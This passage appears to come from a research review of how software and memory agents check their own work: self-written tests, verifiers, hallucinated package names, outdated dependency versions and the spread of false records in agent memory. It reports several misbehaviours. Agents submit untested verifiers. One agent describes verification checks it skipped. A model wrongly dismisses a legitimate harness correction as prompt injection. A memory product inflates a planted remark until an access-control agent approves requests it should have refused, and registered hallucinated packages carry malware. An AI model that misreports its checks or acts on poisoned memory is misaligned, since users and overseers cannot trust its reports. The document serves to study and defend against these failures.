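Rechecking other kinds of finished work carries the same risk. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries changes to an agent's harness and keeps those that help. When the system added a final audit of every answer, the audit made 9 right answers wrong and corrected 5 wrong ones on one memory benchmark, and made 6 wrong and corrected 2 on another. On those benchmarks, the system kept only checks that ran earlier in the task and compared an intermediate result with recorded evidence, such as the original text behind a new memory note.

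### Whether writing more tests helps

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 500 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified. Under the original instructions, models differed greatly in how often they wrote new test files, but this didn't predict how many issues they solved. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

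Those models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions while keeping the model the same. They asked two models to write new test files and two others not to:

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
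| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in issues solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's totals were identical, but 27 issues went from unsolved to solved and another 27 went from solved to unsolved. Each instruction was tried only once per issue, so ordinary variation between runs could account for many of these changes.

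The study suggests that the number of test files an agent writes is a poor measure of how well it has checked its work. It doesn't show that tests are useless, because agents could still run the project's existing tests or check their code with short commands, which count as testing even though they don't create a file. The results also can't rule out some harm from discouraging test files. For Kimi K2 Thinking, they are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2.

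The contents of the files may help to explain this. For all five models that wrote enough files to compare, the files contained more statements that print a value from the running program than assertions, which check a condition automatically. In issues that Claude Opus 4.5 solved, it wrote about 20 print statements and 5 assertions on average. Much of what looks like testing is therefore the agent inspecting printed results, which it can do without first committing to an expected value, but it still has to recognise when a result is wrong.

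More than half of the assertions checked for one exact value. The page-range test does this too, so it repeats the agent's misreading. A less specific check would sometimes be more independent. For example, the agent could check that "3-5" and "5-7" both include page 5, because ranges that share an endpoint should overlap there. Its function would fail on the first range. But an agent that firmly believed ranges exclude their last page probably wouldn't think of this check.

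### Tests of the tests

Agents can also write a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects any proposed solution to a task. Developers could use verifiers to check finished work or to decide which solutions a model should learn from. A verifier is harder to write than a test of one solution, because it must accept every valid solution.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks and tested these verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases. The models could test their drafts on solutions they wrote themselves, but they never saw the hidden cases. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones.

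Much of that apparent strictness came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. These verifiers accounted for 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections in the nine models whose individual judgments the researchers analysed. A rejection from such a verifier gives no information about the solution. In one shopping task, an agent had to identify three office items. It used a list of keywords that left out headphones, so its verifier counted only two items and rejected all nine valid solutions.

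The researchers read the code and records of 16 faulty verifiers, all written by GPT-6 Astra, to find out why the agents' own tests hadn't exposed the faults. In eight cases, the agent submitted the verifier before any valid solution had passed a complete test, and acknowledged this in its final message. In the other eight, the agents had tested only solutions that fitted their mistaken assumptions, which Yin and colleagues call confirmatory self-testing. In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, the agent tested its verifier with a fix in one file, but the verifier rejected valid fixes that changed another. More tests with fixes in the first file would also have passed. The researchers selected these cases to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each kind is.

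For GPT-6 Astra's verifiers, the average rates imply that an acceptance multiplied the odds that a solution was valid by about 12, while a rejection multiplied the odds that it was invalid by about 3. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, where agents checked their own solutions, a pass was instead the weaker evidence, with ratios of 2.3 for a pass and 6.3 for a reported error. One likely reason for the difference is that the verifiers judged solutions from elsewhere, which needn't contain the same mistakes as the verifiers. The tasks and the kinds of error also differed, so the figures don't show how much of the difference this explains.

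In a separate comparison, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort changed its combined score for accepting valid solutions and rejecting invalid ones by no more than 1.3 points out of 100. At higher effort, the model ran out of trial runs on many more tasks, often before it had a finished verifier to test.

Human-made checks are independent of the agent's mistakes, but they can be faulty too. Before the experiment, the researchers excluded 45 of 267 tasks because of confirmed defects in the original benchmarks. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because its software counted skipped tests as passes.

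### Training agents on their own wrong solutions

Luo and colleagues also tried to train models to check and repair their work. The usual method, distillation, trains a smaller student model to imitate complete runs by a stronger teacher. Those runs show how the teacher checks its own solutions, which may contain different mistakes from the student's. The researchers therefore had the teacher take over partway through:

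1. The student works on a task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong.
2. The teacher continues from the same conversation and the same state of the computer. An added instruction tells it to check the solution, repair any errors and check again.
3. The official grader tests the result, and the researchers keep only the successful runs.
4. They remove the added instruction and train the student to imitate only the teacher's part of the run.

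The students were three Qwen3.5 models and the teacher was GLM-5.2. Each student learned from about 7,500 examples. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the teacher's complete runs of the same tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Student | Benchmark | No extra training | Trained on complete teacher runs | Trained on teacher takeovers |
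|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

On TerminalBench2.1, the new method raised the three students' scores by 9.7 to 16.9 points and beat ordinary distillation for each of them. Its advantage was larger on SWE-bench Verified, which used a different harness and wasn't part of the training. There, ordinary distillation made every student worse, while the new method improved two and made the smallest slightly worse.

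Another experiment tested whether it mattered that the unfinished work came from the student. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on the teacher's continuations of unfinished solutions from four models. It did best when the unfinished solutions were its own, solving 33.3% of the tasks, and worst when they were the teacher's, solving 29.2%. The runs varied enough that this difference is suggestive but not conclusive. It does fit the earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that models learned little from artificial errors that differed from their own.

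Part of the improvement came from better first solutions. Averaged over the three students, the accuracy of first solutions rose by 5.5 points, even though the training had covered only what happened after a first solution. The gain between the first and final solutions rose by 7.2 points. That second figure combines detection with repair, so it doesn't show whether the students became better at noticing their mistakes or mainly at fixing the ones they noticed.

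## How does a package the agent merely suggested become part of the software?

An agent's tests may show that its code runs, but they rarely show whether the agent should have used a particular package. A package, such as scandate in the invoice example, is reusable code that its developers publish under a name. A package manager downloads packages from a registry, which is a public catalogue such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Each project has a manifest, a file that lists the packages it needs and the versions it accepts. Many package managers also write a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package they installed.

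Suppose the agent suggests scandate without comparing it with any other package. The table follows that suggestion through the project.

| Where the name appears | What a tool can check | What carries over unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer | Nothing, unless the agent looks the name up | The name and the claim that the package suits the task |
| An import line in the code | Whether the package is installed, once the code runs | The choice of package |
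| The manifest | Whether the name and version exist, once somebody installs them | The choice of package, and often of version |
| The lockfile | Whether later installs use the same versions | Whatever the first install selected |
| Documentation | Usually nothing | The name, the commands and any stated reasons |
| A later session | Whatever the agent decides to look up | The impression that the project has settled on the package |

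An agent that opens the project a month later finds the scandate package in the code, manifest, lockfile and documentation, all because the first agent suggested it in one sentence of its answer.

### Names that models invent

A package the agent suggested may not exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) compared the packages named in 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models with lists from PyPI and npm. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

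The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Asking the model again would therefore expose some inventions but seem to confirm others, as it does with the self-consistent errors that voting can't remove.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned didn't exist at the time, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. The open model in the group, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer worse than the others.

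All five models had 104 invented package names in common. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but account for about 42% of the mentions of nonexistent packages. A second model from another company may therefore produce the same false name, though not necessarily for the same request.

Churilov tested single answers from models that couldn't look anything up. An agent that runs the install command finds out immediately if a package doesn't exist, so invented names probably end up in finished projects less often than these rates suggest.

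### Asking the model or asking the registry

A model can sometimes recognize package names it made up. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether names were valid Python packages, three were right more than 75% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did nearly as well on names from its own answers as on names from other models. CodeLlama called most names valid, whichever model had produced them.

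Having models check for invented packages didn't remove many of them. The researchers asked two open models whether the packages they had just named were valid, and had them answer again, up to five times, if they judged one invalid. The researchers also tried giving the models descriptions of relevant real packages before they answered. The table shows the share of named packages that didn't exist.

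| Model | No remedy | Model checks its own names | Model sees real packages first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.1% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% | 25.5% | 13.4% |

Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, repeated the comparison with eight small open models and four programming languages. Self-checking lowered the average hallucination rate from 29.7% to 25.6%, but so did having the models always pick their most likely next token, without any checking. Showing the models real packages lowered the rate to 18.1%.

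That average includes an increase in JavaScript, where the rate rose for seven of the eight models when they were shown real packages, by 12.7 percentage points on average across all eight. Djire and colleagues suspect the cause was the index of npm packages or the way their system searched it. Outside information evidently has to be relevant as well as real. Even with that information, a model can still invent a name, but looking up the exact name afterwards settles whether the package exists.

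### What a successful install proves

A successful install proves that somebody has published a package under that name. This is useful, since a similar lookup would have shown that the BaseWriter class was invented. But it doesn't show whether the package was the right choice.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 packages an agent suggests don't exist, and that 19 of the 95 real ones don't suit the task. Before the install, a suggested package has a 76% chance of being suitable. A successful install rules out the 5 that don't exist but none of the 19 unsuitable ones, so it raises the chance only to 80%, and repeating the install doesn't raise it further.

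Djire and colleagues also tried to measure suitability. They built each task from the description of a real package, then treated that package and those with the most similar descriptions as suitable. Only 13% to 15% of the packages the models named were in this group, even when it contained ten packages. The measure is rough, because a package with a different description might also do the job, and larger models would probably do better. Still, removing invented names doesn't check whether the remaining packages suit the task.

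Somebody can also register an invented name later, which doesn't make the package a better choice. By November 2026, about six months after the models in Churilov's study invented the 2,282 names, somebody had registered 25 of them. At least one of those packages contained malware. An agent that checked only whether a package existed would have rejected these 25 names in April and accepted them by November.

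### From import line to manifest

An import line can obscure which package the agent chose, because the name in the code may differ from the name in the registry. Python code that imports `sklearn`, for example, needs the package scikit-learn. Earlier versions of Churilov's study therefore counted some correct import lines as invented packages. Fixing this and several smaller errors lowered every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth.

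Agents mostly import packages that the project already uses. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) by coding agents. Of these, 29.5% imported libraries, but only 1.3% added a new dependency, meaning a package the project didn't already rely on. This keeps projects smaller, but it also means that once a package is listed as a dependency, later agents will probably use it without anyone choosing it again.

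When an agent does write a new entry, it must also choose a version. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave 60 tasks to two coding agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each prompt asked for a feature without mentioning a package, and each agent attempted every task three times. The researchers called a version outdated if the entry excluded the latest release. In runs where the agent declared the expected package, the version was outdated in 42 of 146 (29%) for Opus and 54 of 139 (39%) for DeepSeek.

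These averages depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Both agents declared outdated versions in all 30 runs that involved GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a project. GitHub Actions has no package-manager command to look up the latest release, and the agents typed version numbers from memory. On npm and PyPI, neither agent ever declared an outdated version, because they used commands that check the registry or left the version range open. Without the GitHub Actions tasks, the rates would have been 10% and 22%.

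The Java tasks also suggest that checking the registry matters. Opus checked it before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, and 6 of the 30 ended up outdated. DeepSeek did so in only 14 of 30 runs, and 19 of the 30 ended up outdated. In all three runs of one task, DeepSeek wrote version 5.11.4 of a testing package whose latest release was 6.1.3.

An outdated version isn't always a mistake. Both agents sometimes chose an old release of the Kotlin language because the project had to work with an old version of Java. But older releases can contain security flaws that newer ones fix. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, found that 2.5% of the versions that agents added or updated had publicly known vulnerabilities at the time, compared with 1.6% for human developers. A fixed version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices.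 That figure is more informative than the gap between agents and humans, who may have worked on different kinds of task.

### A check before the file is written

Sharma and colleagues built their check, YUL, into the harness, where the agent can't skip it:

1. The agent tries to write a manifest or run an install command that names a version.
2. The harness pauses the action and looks up each package in its registry.
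3. If a package doesn't exist or the entry excludes the latest release, the harness blocks the action.
4. The agent receives a message with the version to use, or a request to replace the invented package with a real one.
5. The agent tries again, and the harness repeats the check.

With the check in place, 39 of Opus's 42 outdated declarations (93%) and 52 of DeepSeek's 54 (96%) ended on the latest release. The researchers demonstrated the block on an invented package only once, so they didn't measure how well it works on invented packages in general.

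Two of the failures show an agent relying on its own memory over outside evidence. In 11 runs, DeepSeek treated the correction as a possible prompt injection, often because the correction named a release newer than the model's training data. It usually accepted the correction in the end, sometimes after checking it against an official source. But in one run it insisted that version 7 of a GitHub action didn't exist, although that was the current release.

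The harness may have contributed to this. DeepSeek's harness returned the correction as an error from the file-writing tool, without identifying its source. Opus's harness identified the source and included instructions to treat such messages as coming from the user. Opus never voiced suspicion. Since the two agents also ran different models, the comparison can't show how much the source label mattered.

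YUL would accept scandate if the manifest allowed its latest release. A lockfile would then keep later installs on the same version, which protects the project from unexpected changes but also preserves a poor choice.

### How react-codeshift spread

Documentation has even fewer automatic checks, because a command in a text file can't fail until somebody runs it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes how an invented package spread this way. On January 14, 2026, Eriksen registered the name react-codeshift on npm. Nobody had published a package under that name, yet 237 repositories on GitHub already referred to it.

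He traced them all to one set of changes from October 2025. It added 47 AI-written "skills", which are instruction files that agents load for particular kinds of task. At least two included instructions to run react-codeshift, a name that seems to combine the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

Most of the spread came from people copying the whole repository. About 100 copies kept the file in the same place, and one user put it in more than 30 other repositories. Somebody translated the instructions into Japanese. Another copy replaced `npx`, the command that downloads and runs a package, with an equivalent command but kept the invented name. An agent that searched GitHub might have taken the 237 repositories as evidence of wide adoption, even though they all repeated the same unchecked claim.

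Eriksen published an empty package named react-codeshift to keep attackers from using the name. New packages that nobody uses typically get a burst of automated downloads on the first day and none afterwards, but this one continued to get one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but he inferred it from download counts, and some of the downloads could have come from people who ran the command themselves.

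On January 13, a search of npm would have shown that react-codeshift didn't exist. A day later, the same search found a package because he had registered one, although it couldn't do any of the things the skills described.

Established companies and projects make similar mistakes. Durnas reports in *What is Slopsquatting?* that Alibaba copied an install command for huggingface-cli, a package name that models had invented, into a public repository's documentation. Eriksen reports in *npx Confusion* that the documentation of MikroORM, a database tool, also named a package that didn't exist. So an agent has good reason to look up package names even when they come from a project's official instructions.

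### When a later agent reads the project

A later agent may read the suggestion before it opens any code. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes several harnesses that automatically load project files such as AGENTS.md into the context. If the first agent wrote "use scandate for dates" in that file, the next one receives the sentence as a project instruction, with no sign that it began as a guess. Notes an agent keeps in its own memory can have a similar effect.

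Instruction files also seem to be more useful when people write them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents performed 7% better on average with files written by a project's developers than with model-written files, which were no better than having no file. The comparison covers coding tasks as a whole, so it doesn't measure how often an agent kept a poor package because a file recommended it.

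### Breaking the loop

The evidence is strongest for lookups outside the model, which can catch invented names and outdated versions. They can't show whether scandate was a better choice than another real package. For that, the project would need a reason for the choice and an occasion to reconsider it.

A useful record would name the requirement, the alternatives and the test that decided between them, such as comparing the dates each package extracted from the same real invoices. A later agent could then tell a tested choice from a guess. The record should include the test results, because an agent can fluently describe checks it never made. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reproduces one conversation in which an agent installed a package the user had named. Asked afterwards whether it had verified the package, the agent listed the checks it should have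 made and admitted skipping them. If a summary kept the list but dropped the admission, a reader could easily mistake the list for a record of completed checks.

None of these studies measured whether a recorded reason changes what a later agent does. Singla and colleagues note that projects rarely contain structured records of the alternatives considered, which also makes realistic tests hard to build. They propose giving agents pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the project already contains a package. Comparing an agent's choices within each pair would show how much the package's presence alone affects them, but the researchers had not yet run this test.

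The proposed benchmark would also reward agents for reusing an appropriate package that a project already has. That is usually sensible, but somebody must first establish that the package is appropriate, and nobody did that for scandate. A project could reconsider a package when new evidence arrives, such as an invoice date that scandate gets wrong, because reopening every choice in every session would waste a lot of work.

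## What happens when an agent reads back its own notes?

An agent's own notes can preserve a choice, such as the library scandate, even without a manifest or a lockfile. A later session retrieves a note, acts on it and writes another. After reading "scandate confirmed" and passing another of its own tests, the agent may note that scandate has worked on two projects. Its memory now contains two records in the library's favour, although the agent still hasn't tried it on a real invoice.

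Acting on a note can also keep an agent from discovering that the note is wrong. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose calls to an online service time out several times. The agent stores the conclusion that the service failed and avoids the service in later sessions. The service may have recovered within minutes, but the agent won't find out unless it calls again.

### How a guess loses its doubt

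Most memory systems store summaries or extracted facts instead of whole conversations, and expressions of doubt are easily lost in the process. According to *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), memory compression methods don't account for how well established a claim is, so they treat words such as "probably" as padding. This would explain Hu's finding that ordinary summaries often drop "unverified" but keep the claim.

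Compression can also make a claim stronger than the original. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) demonstrates this with a planted remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion. Mem0, a memory product, recorded as fact that Alice had administrator clearance, and an access-control agent then approved requests it should have refused.

A long-running agent may summarise its own summaries many times. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls the resulting loss of detail "summarization drift" and warns that it leaves a generic version of events that fails on unusual cases.

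### Agents imitate the records they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that stored past tasks and answers. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one planned short routes for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks in network traffic. For each new task, the harness retrieved one to four similar past tasks as examples. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

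The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. Similar tasks should often have similar answers, so this pattern doesn't prove that the agents copied. The researchers therefore also ran a more direct test.

For the driving agent, the researchers ran a second version of each experiment that retrieved the same past tasks but replaced the agent's stored routes with the correct ones. Any performance gap between the two versions therefore came from errors in the stored routes. A gap appeared at once, and it grew over time when the agent stored every route or every route that a model approved. When the agent stored only routes close to the correct one, the gap gradually closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent outperformed the error-free version.

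The table shows how often each agent succeeded under four rules for adding to memory.

| What the agent adds to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it keeps only the starting examples) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that match the correct one, or come close | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

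Storing everything was worse than learning nothing new, though only slightly for network attacks. The best rule in every column relied on outside evidence, because someone has to know the correct answer to apply it.

A model's own approval was a useful filter in one case. The hospital agent stored only the tasks it considered complete, which more than doubled its success rate compared with storing everything. The driving agent used a model to judge each route, and it performed worse with this filter than with a fixed memory. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites another study in which agents scored their own stored episodes, gave inflated scores to wrong ones and then reused them.

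An agent may follow its memory even when it can work out the right answer. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), the stored examples had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling. Given a new problem whose answer was 61, the agent recognised that 61 was correct but still doubled it to 122. In another case, all the prices and quantities in memory were given "per dozen", and the agent multiplied a correct answer of 10 by 12.

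### Following one fact through 150 cycles

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, followed a single fact through repeated cycles of reading and writing. The fact was a number about a made-up company, such as 68.91 million for "Baldrix Holdings", so no model could know it from training. In the main experiment, the store began with ten records, nine of which gave the number with one digit changed. Each cycle had three steps:

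1. The harness retrieved eight records at random.
2. The model answered a plain question about the number, with no warning that some records might be wrong.
3. The harness added the answer to the store as a new record.

The harness repeated this 150 times and never deleted anything.

The false share is the fraction of the store's records that give a wrong number. The copy function is the probability that the model repeats a falsehood, given the fraction of the retrieved records that state it. The table shows part of this function for five open models, each tested on 44 companies.

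| Model | 2 of 8 false | 4 of 8 false | 6 of 8 false | 7 of 8 false | 8 of 8 false | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5% | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 30 of 44 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 13% | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 31 of 44 |
| Phi-4 | 6% | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 32 of 44 |
| Ministral 8B | 4% | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 36 of 44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 44 of 44 |

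When up to six of the eight retrieved records were false, every model except Qwen repeated the falsehood less often than a random pick from those records would have. These four models therefore tended to lower the share of false records in a store that was only partly false. Most of their runs still ended with a mostly false store, because the runs began with almost no true records to retrieve.

The effect of each new answer depends on the current false share and the size of the store:

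expected change in false share = (chance of writing a falsehood − current false share) ÷ n

Here n is the number of records in the store after the new answer is added. The paper's introduction describes n as the number of records retrieved, but that number is always eight, and the results make sense only if n is the size of the store. The share of false records tends to rise when the model's new answers are false more often than the records already in the store, and each answer changes the share less as the store grows.

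### Why few runs end in between

Gemma starts with nine false records and one true one. The harness retrieves the true record 80% of the time, and Gemma then writes a falsehood with probability 0.93. Otherwise, all eight retrieved records are false, and Gemma always writes a falsehood. The chance of a false first answer is therefore 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1, or about 94%. This is higher than the initial false share of 90%, so the share rises slightly on average.

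If Gemma writes the truth instead, two of the eleven records in the store are true. The harness then retrieves both of them about half the time, and Gemma repeats the falsehood in only 10% of those cases. Overall, the chance that its second answer is false falls to about 51%, well below the 82% of records that are now false. After a false first answer, that chance is about 95%. A single answer can therefore change whether the share of false records tends to rise or fall.

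Chen and colleagues give two of Gemma's runs step by step. In both, the first retrieval returned seven false records and one true one.

| Answers written | First run: latest answer | First run: false share | Second run: latest answer | Second run: false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 9 of 11 (82%) | false | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| 2 | true | 9 of 12 (75%) | false | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| 3 | false | 10 of 13 (77%) | false | 12 of 13 (92%) |
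| 4 | true | 10 of 14 (71%) | false | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| 21 | true | 10 of 31 (32%) | false | 30 of 31 (97%) |
| 150 | true | 11 of 160 (7%) | false | 159 of 160 (99%) |

By the end of the second run, 159 of the 160 records in the store were false. That is the maximum possible, because the harness never deletes a record, so the one true record stays in the store.

Of the 220 runs, 39 ended with a false share of 31% or less, averaging 16%, and 173 ended with a false share of at least 51%, averaging 95%. Only 8 runs (3.6%) ended in between, compared with about 21% if the runs had been spread evenly. The average false share over all runs was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of it, so a team that tracked only the average would have a poor idea of the false share in any one store.

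Runs split into two groups because a model copies a falsehood more often when it retrieves more copies of it. Having two possible answers doesn't alone explain the gap between the groups. When the researchers replaced the model with a random choice that was false 30% of the time, whatever the store contained, 113 of 300 runs ended inside that gap, with a false share between 35% and 50%.

Chance in the early answers doesn't explain everything, though. Gemma's two runs concerned different companies, and across the 220 runs the choice of company and number accounted for 58% of the variation in the final false share, compared with 6% for the choice of model. Perhaps some of the made-up numbers looked more plausible to the models than others. That could also explain why most models favoured the true number when half the retrieved records were false, although they had no other way to know which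 number was true. A run that begins with nine false records reaches an even split only after several true answers, so its true number is probably one that the model already tends to prefer.

Chen and colleagues also simulated the loop using only each model's copy function. The simulation ranked the five models correctly, and its error grew by only about 15% when they measured the function on half of the companies and compared the simulation with runs on the other half. But it failed when they measured the function on just three companies, predicting that Gemma would end mostly false in 9% of runs when the true figure was 68%. Anyone who measures a copy function on only a few facts could badly underestimate the risk.

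GPT-4o ended mostly false in 14 of 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 20, though the researchers had expected these stronger models to do so in fewer than half of their runs. Neither model is recent, and the experiment doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave.

### A test on 36 real capitals

A store that starts mostly false is an extreme case, and agents know more about the real world than about Baldrix Holdings. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 36 capitals from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They used another real capital as the false answer and looked at stores that began with one false record in ten.

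Whether a rare falsehood spreads depends on how often the model repeats it. When the false share of records, f, is small, the harness retrieves a false record in about 8f of the cycles, and usually only one at a time. If the model repeats a lone falsehood with probability c, it writes a falsehood in about 8f × c of the cycles. The false share grows when this exceeds f, which happens when c is more than 1/8.

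This rule gave the right direction in 353 of the 360 runs on capitals and in 39 of 40 runs on made-up companies. But the researchers measured c in the same runs they used it to predict, so this wasn't a forecast. Most runs also moved the same way. Only about 19 of the 360 runs on capitals ended mostly false, so always predicting a fall could have been right as many as 341 times.

Those 19 runs are arguably the more useful finding, because they suggest that a single falsehood about a real capital rarely takes over the store. In a separate experiment that used made-up companies and the same starting mix, Gemma's store ended up mostly false in 10 of 20 runs. Knowledge from training seems to protect the store. Even when all eight retrieved records were false, models repeated the wrong capital only 41% of the time for the capitals they knew best, compared with 71% for those they knew least. For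 made-up companies, the figure was 100%.

Agents mostly write notes about things they can't know from training, such as a user's preferences or a project's quirks. A note about an obscure library's date format is probably more like a claim about the made-up companies than one about the capital of France.

### Early corrections, consistency checks and labels

True records helped most when they arrived early. Adding 15 verified records to the starting store of nine false records and one true one would cut the false share from 90% to 36% (9 of 25). Adding the same 15 after the agent has written 150 false answers would cut it only from 99% to 91% (159 of 175).

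In the experiment, Chen and colleagues added 15 true records early, at regular intervals or late. Of the 15 runs with each schedule, 3 ended mostly false when the records were added early, 5 when they were added at regular intervals and 6 when they were added late, compared with 7 when none were added. Differences of one or two runs mean little alone, but a larger experiment with 45 added records and 220 runs per schedule gave the same order. The average final false share was 59% of the maximum possible with early additions, 67% with regular additions and 77% with late additions.

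The researchers also tried a consistency check, which let a new answer into the store only if it agreed with most of the retrieved records. When the store began with mostly true records, the check helped or did no harm in all five models. When the store began with mostly false ones, the check made all five models worse. Any eight records drawn from the original ten include at least seven false ones, so the check could never admit a true answer. On seven more companies, the average share of false records at the end was 73%, 75% and 93% for three models without the check, and 99.4% with it.

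Majority voting has the same weakness, except that here each vote also decides who can vote next. Chen and colleagues tested only this simple check. Some real systems also use factors such as how recent or useful a record is, and the experiment doesn't show whether those systems would fail in the same way.

Labels showing where each record came from didn't reliably help. When most of the records in a store were false at the start, the labels reduced the number of runs that ended with a mostly false store for only two of the five models. They reduced one model's copying from 80% to 22% but increased another's from 31% to 58%. Since nine of the ten original records were false, knowing that a record was original was no reason to trust it.

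In a follow-up, the labels either matched the truth, pointed the wrong way or were random. All five models did best with accurate labels and worst with misleading ones, and results with random labels were closer to those with misleading ones. So origin labels should help more when the original records in memory are reliable, such as replies from a database. The label that made such a difference in *LaunderBench* described how good the sourcing was, not just where the claim came from.

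### Random retrieval and similarity ranking

Real memory systems usually retrieve the records most similar to the question, instead of a random selection. When Chen and colleagues did this, the proportion of runs that ended with mostly false records fell from 53% to 3% if one in ten records was false at the start, but rose from 93% to 100% if nine in ten were. These figures come from two models, with ten companies each.

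Similarity ranking tended to return the same eight records in every cycle, so new answers had little chance of being retrieved. It also had no basis for ranking true records above false ones, because the question doesn't contain the number and the two differ by only one digit. The answer that was most common in the store at the start therefore tended to prevail. The numerical results for random retrieval shouldn't be applied to a system that ranks its records.

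Random retrieval can also help by revealing a conflict. In stores where 90% of the records were false, four models gave the right answer to a single question only 18% of the time on average. With eight separate retrievals, at least one answer was right 69% of the time. As with voting, such disagreement is a useful warning, but it becomes rare when nearly all the records are false. If only one of 160 records is true, a random selection of eight includes it just 5% of the time.

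All these experiments used stores that only grow. If a system can delete or overwrite records, the true ones may disappear too, and the limit of 159 out of 160 no longer applies.

### When an answer cites a faulty record

A wrong record can make a wrong answer look well supported. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that remember conversations containing text and images. In its opening example, the assistant's memory labels a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user later asks for photos of frangipani, the assistant retrieves the record, cites it and returns the wallflower photo.

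To measure the effect of such errors, the researchers took questions that the assistant had answered correctly and changed the records behind them. In 133 cases, they replaced the relevant fact with a plausible wrong value. In each control case, they kept the facts the same and usually just reordered the sentences. They then replayed the rest of the conversation and asked the questions again.

The assistant answered wrongly in 45% of the cases with a distorted record and 2% of the control cases. It quoted the distorted record as evidence in 97% of the wrong answers that followed a distortion. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the distortions were still in memory. Removing a fact did less damage than replacing it. The assistant answered wrongly in 28% of the cases where a fact was removed, compared with 3% of the controls.

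The damage depended mainly on whether the memory contained the right fact anywhere else:

| Evidence left after a distortion | Wrong answers with the distortion | Wrong answers in the control |
|---|---|---|
| No other record or image gives the fact | 71% | 3% |
| Another record or image still gives the fact | 12% | 2% |

When other evidence was available, wrong answers rose by 10 percentage points instead of 68. But the experiment changed only one fact at a time. An agent that writes the same mistake in several notes would seem to have several sources but would have no independent evidence.

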